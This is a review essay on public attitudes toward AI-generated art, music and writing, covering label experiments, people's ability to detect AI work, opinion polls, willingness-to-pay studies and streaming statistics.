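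*Humans as Creativity Gatekeepers* (Magni, Park and Chao, 2023) reports four experiments with 2,039 people in the United States and Hong Kong. Participants consistently thought that AI systems put in less effort than people, but only sometimes rated the AI work as less creative. In the first experiment, 131 students rated the creativity of paintings in an Australian Aboriginal style at 3.43 out of 5 when they were labelled as AI work and 3.65 when they were labelled as human work, an effect size of about 0.26. The creativity score included authenticity, which matters a great deal in Aboriginal painting, so the gap may not come from perceived effort.

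The fourth experiment is the best test, because it varied the maker and the effort separately. According to *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, participants rated high-effort people as most creative, followed by low-effort people, high-effort AI systems and low-effort AI systems. Since even low-effort people ranked above high-effort AI, either effort explains only part of the gap, or people don't count a machine's effort in the same way, perhaps because a painter gives up hours of life to work and a computer doesn't.

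In another experiment described in the same review, people who watched robots draw portraits rated the drawings higher than people who only read that a robot had drawn them. Bellaiche and colleagues suggest that the watchers were responding to visible effort. But the watchers could sit for a portrait themselves, and the robots seemed to look back and forth between the sitter and the page, so they may have enjoyed the encounter more than they admired the effort.

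### The hand of the artist

People value an original painting more than an identical copy. George Newman and Paul Bloom tested two reasons for this in *Art and authenticity* (2012). One is that the original results from a unique creative act, which they call a performance. The other is contagion, the feeling that something of the artist passes into an object through touch.

*The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork* (Jarrett, 2012) describes two of five experiments. In one, 180 people estimated the value of two paintings of the same covered bridge. Those who read that two artists had painted the bridge by coincidence valued the paintings about equally. Those who read that one artist had copied the other valued the copy especially low and the original especially high. In the other experiment, 256 people read about a sculptor or a furniture maker who worked either by hand or with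 machinery. Working by hand made the sculpture seem much more valuable, but it mattered far less for the furniture.

On this account, people value an AI-generated picture less because no artist touched it and because many of them doubt that anyone performed a creative act. That would fit the strong link Raj's experiments found between perceived authenticity and ratings.

However, contagion can't explain why people mark down a story or digital image labeled as AI-made, since nobody has touched the file, whoever made it. *The Mind in the Object* compared objects produced by people or machines, with symbolic content that came from a person or from software. Its proposed mechanism, which concerns human expression, held for objects that carry a symbolic meaning but not for functional or decorative ones. Physical touch, scarcity and creative performance could not account for the results, which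 suggests that people are responding to the artist's mind rather than the artist's touch.

### A mind behind the work

Many people expect art to express something its maker felt or meant, and they believe machines have little capacity to feel. If this is why they rate work lower when it is labeled as AI-made, the label should matter most when they are looking for meaning.

*Where does the bias begin?* tested how an AI label affected 126 students' liking for 30 paintings, all of them AI-generated. Some students saw each painting for half a second while keeping a four-digit number in mind, and rated it on first impression. The rest looked at each painting for at least five seconds and had to think about its meaning. On a seven-point scale, the AI label lowered liking by 0.11 points in the hurried group and 0.45 in the reflective group.

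The explanation predicts this result, but the groups differed in several ways. The reflective group had more time and free attention. The researchers also told these students to consider each painting's "intended creative meaning", which may have made them wonder whether an AI system intends anything.

In a further experiment with 127 people, some participants saw each painting with about 30 words of interpretation, for example that the muted grays of a snowy forest might evoke stillness or longing. The texts were the same under both labels and never mentioned a maker, but they narrowed the gap in liking between the labels. This result fits the claim that people struggle to find meaning in a picture when they assume nobody put any there. It fits less well with the stronger claim that the whole problem is an AI system's lack of feelings, because the texts didn't give the system any.

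Raj's experiments came closer to testing the belief itself by giving readers an article on AI's emotional abilities. The article did not reliably shrink the penalty, but readers may not have believed it.

In some cases, people also seem not to need a maker who has feelings. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* cites Hatsune Miku, a virtual pop star whose fans go to concerts and buy merchandise, and the ordinary pleasure of a well-designed chair. The chair is the better example, because people write Hatsune Miku's songs and her fans may be responding to human feeling. But people rarely interpret a chair, and a defender of this explanation can say that it only ever applied to works that people interpret.

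### The belief that only people create

In *Defending humankind*, Kobe Millet and colleagues argue that AI art threatens many people's belief that creativity sets humans apart. Participants in their four experiments found AI-labeled work less creative and then felt less awe, which could explain why they liked it less. The drop was larger among people who believed more strongly that only humans can be creative.

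The link between low ratings and the belief that only humans can be creative is the best evidence that people dislike AI art because it feels threatening, but the link has a simpler explanation. Someone with that belief will give an AI-labeled picture a low creativity score just to be consistent, whether or not the picture feels like a threat. Millet and colleagues measured the belief rather than assigning it at random, so the causal headline of UBC News' *People dislike AI art because it threatens their humanity* (2023) claims more than the experiments show. PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable* adds that it is unknown why strong believers mark AI art down, and that all the participants came from two Western countries.

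If AI art threatens people's self-image, those who think of themselves as creative should mind it most. *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias* found that people with a strong creative identity had a stronger preference for pictures they thought a person had made. But this analysis used participants' own beliefs about the source, so some of them may have liked a picture first and then decided that a person must have made it. Raj's experiments also cast doubt on the explanation, because a sense of threat to human identity accounted for none of the penalty.

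### Five experiments in Shanghai

*Will people embrace AI art?* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests several of these explanations on similar groups of people. The research comes from East China Normal University, and its five main experiments had 427 participants, all students without art training. Two pilot studies supplied AI-generated paintings and ratings from people who saw them without labels.

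| Experiment | Students | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Human or AI label on paintings | Lower scores under the AI label, with a smaller gap among students who viewed AI favorably |
| 2 | 60 | Human artist, ordinary AI, or slow and costly AI | Human work scored highest; the slow AI beat the ordinary one except on liking |
| 3 | 120 | Whether a company would use AI to help its artists or to replace them | Students chose AI-labeled paintings less often when AI would replace artists |
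| 4 | 85 | Instructions to attend to emotion or to technique | The instructions made no difference to what students attended to |
| 5 | 102 | Human, AI or no label on ideas for using new materials | No reliable difference |

The effect sizes reported for the first experiment range from 0.63 to 0.92, which is large for this field. When calculated from the test statistics using the spread of within-person differences, they range from 0.44 to 0.65. Each painting kept the same label throughout, so a difference in quality between the two sets of paintings could have affected the result, but their pilot ratings were about equal.

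For the second experiment, the researchers invented a program called SuperPainter, which had supposedly cost 500 million yuan to develop and needed 30 to 40 minutes per picture. Students ranked its effort below a human's and above an ordinary AI's, and their ratings of creativity, beauty and refinement followed the same order. This supports the effort explanation, although students may simply have expected better pictures from such an expensive program.

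The difference was largest in the third experiment, in which students chose between pairs of paintings for an illustration company. Both groups favored the human label, but the threat of replacement lowered students' preference for AI-labeled work (effect size 1.26). Zhang and colleagues conclude that feeling threatened makes the bias worse. However, in the replacement version, choosing the AI painting also meant voting to dismiss artists, so students could have avoided it out of sympathy for the artists, without feeling that human creativity was in danger.

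The fourth experiment failed to test emotion as intended, so its only evidence on emotion comes from an analysis the researchers added afterward. Students said they paid more attention to the emotion in paintings labeled as human-made, and this attention was associated with higher ratings.

In the last experiment, students rated suggestions such as making belts from a flexible resin, and the label made no reliable difference to how novel or useful the ideas seemed. Explanations based on effort or threat would predict a difference here too, because an AI system spends no more effort on a use for resin than on a painting, and it threatens inventors as well as artists. The null result therefore favors explanations specific to art, such as authenticity or a mind behind the work. The support is weak because the experiment also switched from pictures to text and from beauty to usefulness. For novelty,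 the data were less than twice as likely under "no difference" as under "some difference", and for usefulness about five times as likely.

None of the five experiments set one explanation directly against another, so the series can't rank them.

### Why mediation does not prove a cause

Much of the evidence for these explanations comes from mediation analysis, in which researchers check how much of the label's effect disappears when they hold a measured belief, such as perceived effort, constant. Several different chains of cause would produce the same numbers:

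- AI label → "this took little effort" → lower liking
- AI label → lower liking → "this took little effort"
- AI label → irritation with AI in general → lower scores for both effort and liking

The belief about effort lowers liking only in the top chain. In the middle chain, people dislike the picture and then find a reason. In the bottom chain, the two ratings fall together, and changing people's minds about effort wouldn't raise liking. Random assignment shows that the label started the chain, but not the order of what followed.

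Measuring more beliefs helps only partly. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026) asks creators about their own work with and without AI, and measures how much love, effort, quality, uniqueness and expense they see in it. It predicts that creators will see less love in work made with AI and therefore find it less authentic, even with the other four beliefs held constant. This design can show which belief is most closely associated with authenticity. But because the creators form all five beliefs themselves, it doesn't make the order of causes any clearer.

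To test whether beliefs about effort matter, researchers have to assign them, as they assign the label. They could show four groups the same picture and tell each group that either a person or an AI system made it, in either two or forty hours. If the label affects ratings only by changing beliefs about effort, people told the same number of hours should give the same rating whether the maker was a person or an AI system. The fourth experiment by Magni and colleagues came close to this design, and its results suggest that the ratings would still differ.

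The other explanations need their own tests. To test the contact explanation, researchers could present the same AI-generated design either as a print or as a painter's handmade copy. To test the human-uniqueness explanation, they could first give some participants a persuasive article on creativity in other animals, then see whether the AI label matters less to them. The main difficulty, as SuperPainter shows, is that a story meant to change one belief easily changes another.

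### Moral objections

People may also rate AI work lower because they object to how it was made. Image generators may put illustrators out of work. Companies have trained these generators on artists' pictures without permission, and running them uses electricity and water. *Where does the bias begin?* treats such objections as value judgments, distinct from a failure to appreciate a picture.

The difference matters because moral objections have different remedies. Someone who objects to unlicensed training should think better of a model trained only on licensed pictures, even if it works in two seconds, but licensing shouldn't sway someone who cares about effort. In Messer's study, a painter described as having trained a model on his own images scored higher for authenticity. That description both removed the problem of permission and made the work more personal, so the result doesn't show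 which change raised the score.

Rating scales also fail to separate dislike from protest, since a viewer can find a picture beautiful and still give it two out of seven as a protest.

### Is it a bias?

Most researchers in this field call the attribution effect a bias. Magni and colleagues state the premise behind that term, that creativity belongs to the work itself and should not depend on who made it. If that is right, anyone who responds to the label is making a mistake. Philosophers have long disputed a similar premise in arguments about forgery.

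The standard example is *The Disciples at Emmaus*, which sold in 1937 as a Vermeer and lost most of its value once people learned that the forger Han van Meegeren had painted it. Alfred Lessing argued in 1965 that the discovery couldn't make the picture any less beautiful, because the paint on the canvas hadn't changed. He thought it lacked originality, since Vermeer had worked out how to paint this way in the seventeenth century and van Meegeren only repeated it. Denis Dutton thought this argument gave too much weight to appearances. He held that even a painting is the end point of a performance, and that appreciating it includes judging what the performer achieved. a-n reports that Newman drew on this idea in the research on originals and copies.

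Lessing and Dutton disagree about whether origin affects beauty, but both let it count toward a work's value as art. On either view, whether a response to the label is a bias depends on what people are asked to rate. Rating a picture's colors lower after reading "AI" is a mistake, but rating the picture as less skillful or less profound may not be, because those words partly describe what somebody did. The pooled experiments show the largest drop in judgments of meaning and skill, and smaller drops for color and beauty, which are harder to defend.

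People can also apply a reasonable standard to false information. For example, a viewer who values effort might wrongly assume that Jason Allen's picture took two minutes to make.

*The Vanity of Small Differences* argues that even contagion effects are not plainly irrational in judgments about art, though they may begin in magical thinking. They look like the clearest case of error because nothing of the sculptor really passes into the bronze. Psychology can't decide whether they are errors. As Newman points out in Pacific Standard's *Why Original Artworks Move Us More Than Reproductions*, the experiments show what people think makes an original valuable, which may differ from what actually makes it valuable.

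Zhang and colleagues also defend low ratings as a possible "rational response" by people protecting human agency in the arts. This may be a good reason to support human artists, but it isn't evidence that a particular picture is worse. Someone who lowers a beauty rating for that reason is rating something other than the picture's beauty.

The comparison with forgery has limits. New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) objects that real forgeries never match all the qualities of their originals, so the philosophers' perfect copy is imaginary. Label experiments avoid this problem because both groups see the same image. More importantly, Dutton objects to forgeries because they misrepresent what their makers achieved, while an AI-generated picture with an accurate label doesn't misrepresent anything. Dutton's approach would then have viewers ask what the person who used the system achieved, which they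 can seldom work out from the label "made by AI".

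## How people judge work when nobody says who made it

In label experiments, researchers tell people who made a work, but most pictures and songs online have no reliable label. People then decide for themselves who made a work, and they are often wrong. They also tend to think that a human made the works they like.

### How well people can tell

How accurately people identify AI work depends heavily on which works a test contains. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), 1,664 people correctly classified an average of 85.2% of images in a mix of real photographs of faces and portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), Pavão tested 165 people on deliberately difficult images, and they were only 54% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. Both tests compared AI images with photographs, not paintings or drawings,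 and neither figure is a general measure of human ability.

In *Echoes of Humanity*, Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) played people pairs of songs in June and July 2025, one from a user of the AI generator Suno and one from an independent musician. When the songs were paired at random, listeners who picked one as the AI song were right 53% of the time, no better than chance. When the two songs sounded alike, they were right 66% of the time, perhaps because they could compare voices and production without different genres distracting them. In 43% of answers, listeners said that both songs or neither came from AI, or that they couldn't tell, so only about a third of all answers were correct. People who had played an instrument for over ten years or already knew about AI music did better.

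The streaming company Deezer (2025) announced that 97% of 9,000 people in eight countries had failed to tell AI-generated music from human music. According to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025), participants heard three rock samples, two from AI and one from a 1970 album by the band Juicy Lucy. Deezer does not explain what counted as failing. If participants had to get all three right, seven in eight people guessing at random would fail, so the figure is a poor measure of what listeners can hear. The announcement also promotes Deezer's own detection tool.

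Readers already struggled to recognize text from much older systems. *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle* cites a study in which readers' accuracy in telling human from AI text was 58% with GPT-2 and 50% with its successor, GPT-3. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short passages, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. Participants who were told after each pair whether they were right became more accurate. Those without feedback made the most errors when they felt most confident.

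People also find it hard to tell how much AI contributed to a text. In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, raters could label a text as human-written, AI-written or a mixture. Of 30 texts that people had written alone, raters labeled 12 as mixed, 13 as AI-written and only five as human-written. They correctly labeled 23% of texts that AI had lightly edited and 30% of those it had heavily edited.

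### The AI Art Turing Test

In autumn 2024, the blog Astral Codex Ten asked its readers to sort 50 pictures into human and AI work. Humans made 24 of them, from fifteenth-century panel paintings to recent digital illustrations, and AI generated the other 26. The 11,123 people who took the test had a median score of 60%.

The test in Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* was deliberately hard. The blogger left out AI pictures with garbled text or misshapen hands, and most of those in the recognizable "house style" of the generator DALL-E. People would probably have done better on a random sample of the AI pictures online in 2024.

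Many respondents judged by style, although the blogger had warned them not to. They took all the AI-made Impressionist pictures for human work, and the only human one, a village scene by Paul Gauguin, for AI work. They also took human digital art for AI work, and only 16% recognized Mitchell Stuart's *Victorian Megaship* as human. About 60% attributed an 1827 painting by Ingres to AI, perhaps because its Greek lettering looks like garbled English. Professional artists scored 66%, somewhat better than average, and five people got 49 of the 50 pictures right.

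### People think a human made their favorite

After sorting the pictures, respondents named their favorite, and the two most popular choices were both AI-generated. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) used the published answers to study how liking a picture relates to who people think made it. The 9,152 people who had named a favorite and also judged who made it called it human-made 76.6% of the time. Respondents with other favorites called those same pictures human-made only 54.6% of the time.

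People who call most pictures human-made could distort this comparison, and so could pictures that look human-made to almost everyone. Chen and colleagues dealt with both by comparing each answer with what they would expect from that person and that picture.

Suppose a woman calls 60% of the pictures human, eight points more than the average respondent, and 40% of all respondents call a certain picture human. She would have roughly a 48% chance of calling that picture human, or about 70% if it is her favorite. Across all respondents, the estimated difference between favorites and other pictures is 22.1 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.8 points, or 2.5 if it includes uncertainty from the choice of pictures.

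The difference was positive for all 50 pictures and almost the same for AI-generated favorites (21.8 points) as for human ones (22.4), so it can't come only from people recognizing a famous painting they love. Among respondents who had seen none of the pictures before, the difference was 22.6 points. Someone who loves old landscapes might also assume that every old landscape is human work, so Chen and colleagues compared each favorite only with pictures that the same people tended to call human. The difference was still about 20 points.

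People who disliked AI art also chose AI-generated works as favorites. The table compares the respondents who rated AI art lowest with those who rated it highest.

| | Most hostile to AI art | Most favorable to AI art |
|---|---|---|
| Chose an AI-generated favorite | 47% | 60% |
| Believed a person had made it, among those who chose one | 80% | 56% |
| Other respondents who believed this of the same pictures | 54% | 38% |
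| Chose an AI-generated favorite and believed a person had made it | 37% | 34% |
| Correct answers across all pictures | 64% | 60% |

AI pictures made up 52% of the test, so the hostile group chose them only slightly less often than someone picking at random. The hostile group scored higher overall than the most favorable group, so a lack of skill doesn't explain their mistakes about their favorites. They made these mistakes partly because the AI pictures they chose also looked human to other people. But when Chen and colleagues compared the two groups' beliefs about the same favorites, the hostile group was still about nine points more likely to believe a person had made them.

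Their choices don't show that their dislike was insincere. As Astral Codex Ten points out, people may be tired of seeing so much bad AI art, and the blogger had picked these pictures for their quality. The respondents also gave their opinion of AI art after the test, so the test may have influenced that opinion. All of them were volunteers from one blog's readership, so the percentages may not hold for the wider public.

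### Poems by ChatGPT and by famous poets

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery of the University of Pittsburgh published two experiments on poetry in 2024. As Smithsonian Magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?* describes, 1,634 people each read five poems by a famous poet and five that ChatGPT-3.5 wrote in that poet's style. They identified the source correctly 46.6% of the time, according to The Decoder's *People prefer AI poetry to Shakespeare when they don't know it's AI*. This was slightly worse than guessing, because they were more likely to think a human wrote ChatGPT's poems than the poets' own.

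In the second experiment, 696 people rated ten poems, half of them by ChatGPT, on fourteen qualities such as beauty and wit. One group read that a named poet had written each poem, and another read that an AI program had. The first group gave ratings 0.81 points higher on a seven-point scale of how good a poem was. The poets' names, which the first group saw, may have caused some of that gap.

A third group of 230 people were not told who wrote the poems, and guessed the source of each one after rating it. They rated ChatGPT's poems 5.30 on average and the poets' poems 4.18. This preference doesn't make ChatGPT the better poet, and Davis (2024) argues that its poetry is bad in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*.

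Chen and colleagues reanalyzed this group's answers with the method they had used for the pictures. For each extra point a reader gave a poem for quality, the chance that the reader would credit it to a human was 11.5 percentage points higher. The link was equally strong for poems by ChatGPT and by the poets. Since these readers liked ChatGPT's poems more, anyone who used enjoyment as a clue to authorship would often have been misled.

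### Why liking and belief go together

People may enjoy a work more because they believe a person made it. Label experiments show that beliefs about the maker can have this effect, and the poetry results are consistent with it. Readers without labels rated poems they believed to be human-written 0.89 points higher than poems they believed to be AI-written, close to the 0.81-point gap between the labeled groups. In the picture test, the link between liking and belief was also strongest among the people most hostile to AI art, at 24.8 points compared with 16.6 among the most favorable. Hostile people may care more about who made a picture, which could explain the difference.

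People's response to a work could also influence who they think made it. A reader moved by a poem may conclude that somebody must have felt something while writing it. Porter and Machery proposed this explanation, and it could account for the 16.6 points that remain among people who admire AI art. When respondents to the picture test mentioned qualities such as beauty, emotion or creativity in their written explanations, they had called the picture human 80% of the time. However, only 1.7% of the explanations mentioned these qualities, while 13.9% mentioned technical clues such as badly drawn hands, so either few people reason this way or few notice that they do.

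A third possibility is that some other quality of the work makes people both enjoy it and believe a person made it. A viewer who finds a picture purposeful, for example, may do both. Comparing the same person and the same picture doesn't rule this out, because the impression is specific to one person's view of one picture. The same problem arises in the music experiment by Stammer and colleagues, where tracks that sounded more human to listeners who were given no labels also tended to be better liked (a correlation of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match). Suno's tracks sounded more human than Stable Audio's and were also more popular, so a better generator could explain much of the link.

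People may also want their answers to be consistent. In a 2018 experiment by Rebecca Chamberlain and colleagues, people gave lower ratings to images they took for computer-generated, whether they rated the images first or guessed the source first. The order of the questions doesn't show which explanation is right, because someone who rates a work first may already have a hunch about who made it.

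To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change how much people enjoy a picture without changing the picture or hinting at who made it. They could show everyone the same pictures and play pleasant music to some viewers. If people treat enjoyment as evidence of a human maker, those who hear the music should guess more often that a person made the pictures. If belief affects enjoyment but enjoyment doesn't affect belief, the music should make no difference to their guesses.

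Researchers could then tell some listeners that the music might be improving their mood. Chen and colleagues propose such a reminder, based on a 1983 finding that a good mood makes people more satisfied with their lives unless someone points out its cause. The reminder should weaken the effect if people were mistaking pleasure from the music for pleasure in the picture. Another group could guess who made the pictures without rating them, which would remove any pressure to make the two answers match. The experiment would still need a comparison group that hears neutral sounds, because music might also change how closely people look or how much meaning they see.

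### When people wrongly accuse an artist

In October 2026, the musician and YouTuber Benn Jordan rejected repeated accusations of using AI artwork. In *Not Everything is AI Art*, Jordan writes that every video on the channel in the last couple of years had drawn disappointed or angry comments shaming its creator for using AI art.

This is Jordan's own account, but the picture test suggests why a popular creator would keep meeting such accusations. Respondents attributed human-made pictures to AI 37% of the time. Even for the picture they most often recognized as human work, a skull by Jean-Michel Basquiat, 14% chose AI. These rates are probably too high for everyday life, because respondents had to choose between human and AI and ordinary viewers don't. But if even one viewer in a hundred makes this mistake, a video with 100,000 viewers has 1,000 who might accuse its creator of using AI.

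When respondents explained a judgment with words such as "generic" or "soulless", they had attributed the picture to AI 78% of the time. An accusation of using AI may therefore partly express a low opinion of the picture, and artists may be more likely to be accused when people dislike their work. Digital artists face an added risk because people associate their style with AI.

Milička and colleagues warn of a similar danger in schools, where an overconfident teacher may accuse a student of cheating. Feedback helped their participants, but someone who accuses an illustrator in a comment section rarely gets any.

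## What people say they accept and what they pay for

People who say they accept AI in creative work may mean any of four things. They may approve of it. They may tolerate it, disliking it but not wanting a ban or going out of their way to avoid it. They may watch, read or listen to the results, whether or not they know how they were made. Or they may value an AI-generated work as highly as the same work by a person. These don't always go together. A film fan who thinks studios shouldn't use AI to write scripts may still buy a ticket to a film with an AI-written script, enjoy it, and feel it was worth less than the price.

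Polls mostly measure approval and tolerance, while streaming and sales figures measure consumption. The best evidence on value comes from experiments in which people give up real money or time.

### Which film jobs people would give to AI

In *AI and Filmmaking* (2025), YouGov asked 1,106 adult US citizens on October 2–5, 2025 whether fifteen uses of AI by filmmakers were acceptable. The margin of error is about four percentage points, and YouGov names no outside sponsor in the results. The table shows nine of the fifteen uses.

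| Use of AI in making a film | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating subtitles | 64% | 17% | 18% |
| Generating visual effects | 61% | 21% | 18% |
| Editing footage and assembling scenes | 45% | 34% | 21% |
| Composing the score | 37% | 44% | 19% |
| Generating all visuals and sound from a human-written script | 33% | 42% | 25% |
| Writing the script | 25% | 57% | 18% |
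| Making an entire film without human actors or writers | 18% | 63% | 19% |
| Playing a role that a human actor would normally play | 18% | 65% | 17% |
| Replacing all actors with AI-generated characters | 11% | 75% | 14% |

More people accepted than rejected AI for subtitles, effects and editing, while clear majorities rejected it for writing and acting. The amount of work AI does can't fully explain this difference. A third (33%) of respondents accepted AI generating every image and sound from a human-written script, which would leave actors with nothing to do, but only 11% accepted replacing all the actors. Some of the 33% may have pictured an animated film. But 18% accepted a film with neither human actors nor human writers, which would put more people out of work than replacing only the actors. The word "replacing" seems to put people off, much as the threat of replacement put off the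 students in Zhang's experiment.

A second source, Luminate's *U.S. Consumers Are Most Uncomfortable With AI Actors and Screenplays* (2026), gives a similar order. It subtracts the share of US consumers who feel uncomfortable with each use of AI from the share who feel comfortable. Net comfort was positive for sound effects (+11 points), visual effects (+10), animation (+7) and dubbing (+2), and negative for most other uses. Digital replicas of actors and fully synthetic performers caused the most discomfort. About a third of respondents were indifferent, so many people tolerate AI uses without approving of them. Luminate sells data to entertainment companies, so it has an interest in the subject but no obvious reason to favor one answer.

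### Songs and paintings

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 US adults from June 9 to 15, 2025, using a panel recruited through random samples of home addresses rather than online opt-in. Pew's *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react* reports how respondents said they would react to learning that AI had made a painting they "really like." They were almost evenly split, with 49% saying they would like it less and 48% saying their view wouldn't change. For a song, the figures were 38% and 58%.

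These answers are roughly consistent with the label experiments. If half the public marks a painting down somewhat and the other half doesn't, the average rating falls only a little. But respondents were imagining how they would react to a label, and people don't always predict their own reactions well.

The surveys and experiments differ on age. In Pew's survey, 66% of adults under 30 would like the painting less, compared with 36% of those 65 and older. YouGov also found younger people more hostile to most uses of AI in film. For example, 23% of under-30s found it acceptable to use AI for the score, compared with 44% of over-65s. Gallup (2026), in a survey with Bentley University, found that 49% of Americans felt negative about businesses using AI to create advertisements and 19% felt positive. Young adults were the most critical. In De Rooij's pooled experiments, however, older participants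 showed a stronger bias.

Timing may explain part of the conflict. De Rooij's studies ended in September 2024, and young people's attitudes seem to have hardened since. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) describes a Luminate study in which net interest in AI music fell from −13% to −20% between May and November 2025, most notably among young listeners. Polls and experiments also measure different things. A student may object to AI art on behalf of working illustrators and still rate a particular AI-labeled picture highly.

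*Majority in Netherlands want labels for AI-generated music* (NL Times, 2026) reports that 78% of 2,000 respondents aged 13 and over in the Netherlands consider it important that a real person makes music, up from 71% in 2025 and 68% in 2024. GfK ran the survey for the NVPI, a Dutch entertainment trade body, which published it in June 2026. The NVPI's members earn their money from human musicians, so it had an interest in the result. Resistance to AI music was slightly lower among 13- to 17-year-olds and varied little among adults, so the survey doesn't show a large age gap.

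### Assistance and full generation

The most useful poll for separating views on AI-assisted music from views on AI-generated music comes from Deezer, which has a commercial interest in the subject because it licenses its AI detector to other companies. Deezer paid Ipsos to survey 9,000 people in eight countries and published the results in November 2026. Of these people, 45% would accept a favorite artist using AI for production, mixing or mastering, while 54% found it unacceptable for that artist to use AI to create a full track with little human involvement.

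The two figures are closer than they look, because one counts people who accept a practice and the other counts people who reject one. If 45% accept AI mixing, the other 55% object to it or have no view. The poll is consistent with people minding full generation more than assistance, but it doesn't show that most people approve of assistance. Only 35% thought AI could be a valuable tool for making music. In the United States, that share fell by 17 points in a year, to 37%.

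Most people surveyed want labels on both fully AI-generated and AI-assisted music. In the same survey, 80% agreed that platforms should clearly label both. In France, 88% wanted labels on fully generated tracks and 90% on assisted ones. More than three-quarters of the Dutch respondents wanted labels on AI-generated music. Search Engine Journal's *Pew: Most Americans Want AI Labels, Few Trust Detection* reports on a survey by Pew, which has no stake in a streaming service. It found that 76% of Americans think it is extremely or very important to know whether AI or a person made pictures, videos or text, but only 12% were confident that they could tell for themselves.

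People can want AI work labeled without rejecting it, just as a shopper may want the country of origin on a jar of honey and buy the jar whatever the label says. Agreeing that labels would be good also commits respondents to nothing, which may be why such large majorities agree in every survey.

Answers about listening are less firm. In the first edition of the survey, which Ipsos carried out in October 2025, Deezer reported that 66% of streaming users would listen to fully AI-generated music at least once out of curiosity, while 40% would skip it without listening. Those shares add up to 106%, so at least 6% of users said they would do both. The question closest to value in any of these polls was about pay, and 69% of respondents thought fully AI-generated music should earn lower payouts than human-made music.

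### Paying to finish a story

In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) tested whether labeling a story as AI-written changes what readers give up for it. In December 2024, they recruited 654 Americans through Prolific. Everyone read a short biography of Jason Brown, an acclaimed fiction writer, and then the opening of an unpublished story "representative of Jason Brown's writing". GPT-4 had written the story after summarizing Brown's style. Half of the participants were told nothing more about the author and saw a picture of a person at a typewriter. The other half were told that ChatGPT had written the story and saw a picture of a robot at a laptop.

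The story follows a professor who can't finish a novel and gets an email from a student who has used AI to find ideas for an assignment. It stops as the professor begins to reply. Participants then stated the most they would give up to read the ending, both in money from a fifty-cent bonus and in minutes of typing out text, up to six. The two questions came in random order.

The payment method gave participants a reason to offer exactly what the ending was worth to them. The researchers told them that a random draw would select either money or work as the form of payment, and then a price. Anyone who had offered at least that price would read the ending and pay the price drawn, not the amount offered. If the ending is worth 20 cents to a reader, her best choice is to offer exactly 20. If she offers 10 and the price is 15, she misses an ending she would gladly have bought. If she offers 30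 and the price is 25, she pays more than the ending is worth to her.

Participants made these offers before rating the story on seven statements, such as whether the narrator sounded authentic and whether a top literary journal should publish it. The researchers combined the answers into a quality index.

| Measure | Readers who assumed Brown wrote it | Difference under the AI label | Margin of error |
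|---|---|---|---|
| Money offered for the ending | 18.0 cents | −0.2 cents | ±2.5 cents |
| Work offered for the ending | 2.34 minutes | −0.04 minutes | ±0.25 minutes |
| Time spent on the opening | 162 seconds | −4 seconds | ±13 seconds |
| Quality index, in standard deviations | 0.14 | −0.28 | ±0.15 |

Readers judged the story more harshly when they believed AI had written it, especially on authenticity, literary merit and atmosphere. But the AI label made no detectable difference to how much money or work they offered, or to how long they spent reading.

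Abel and Johnson then asked participants whether they would have offered a different amount if the author had been human instead of AI, or vice versa. 61.9% said no, 36.6% said they would pay more for human writing and 1.5% said they would pay more for AI writing. Among people who preferred human writing, the most common reasons were that it is more meaningful (81.1%) and that they care about writers' livelihoods (63.9%). When the story was labeled as AI-written, this group rated it half a standard deviation lower and spent slightly less time on it, but the label made no detectable difference to how much money or work they offered.

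Abel and Johnson conclude that a professed bias against AI may not be a reliable guide to what people will pay. But their experiment can't distinguish between a bias that has no effect on offers and one that lowers them as much as the drop in quality ratings would predict. Among all participants, a quality rating one standard deviation higher went with an offer 4.8 cents higher. At that rate, a ratings drop of 0.28 standard deviations should lower offers by about 1.3 cents, well within the margin of error of 2.5 cents. For the roughly 240 people who said they valued human writing more, the expected drop is about 2.4 cents, but the margin of error is also wider, at around 4 cents if the label groups were equal in size.

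The result rules out a large effect. Offers under the AI label could have been up to 2.8 cents (about 15%) lower, but probably not more. A publisher would notice a 15% fall in revenue, but one might expect a much larger drop from readers who call human writing more meaningful.

The timing of the offers also limits the result. Participants chose midway through the story, when they had spent nearly three minutes on it and wanted to know what the professor would do. Someone deciding whether to start a book labeled as AI-written doesn't yet have that curiosity. Abel and Johnson find the similar reading times partly reassuring, because participants chose how closely to read from the first line. But participants had already agreed to take part for $2.50, unlike someone browsing in a bookshop, who can put the book back.

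They also made their offers in private, and the price came out of their bonus. None of it went to a writer, so people who worry about writers' livelihoods had no reason to pay more for the human version. *Creative destruction* (2026) uses a design that can test that motive, in which some consumers learn that a game's human producer will receive the amount they name.

Raj's experiment with a ten-cent bonus also found that the label had no effect on a real choice, which supports Abel and Johnson's result. Both experiments used small stakes and took place before attitudes hardened in the polls of 2025 and 2026.

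### What streaming figures measure

Streaming services now receive large amounts of AI-generated music that few people play. AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music* reports that Oliver Schusser, a vice president at Apple Music, said in an April 2026 interview that more than a third of the tracks delivered to the service were "100% AI" but made up less than 0.5% of listening. In a later open letter, Apple put the share at under 1% of plays, according to AppleInsider's *Audio that relies too heavily on AI generated sound*.

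*AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all deliveries on peak days. These tracks account for 1–3% of streams, and Deezer found that up to 85% of those streams in 2025 were fraudulent, generated to collect royalties. If that rate still holds, genuine plays of AI-generated tracks make up as little as 0.15–0.45% of all streams, close to Apple's figure.

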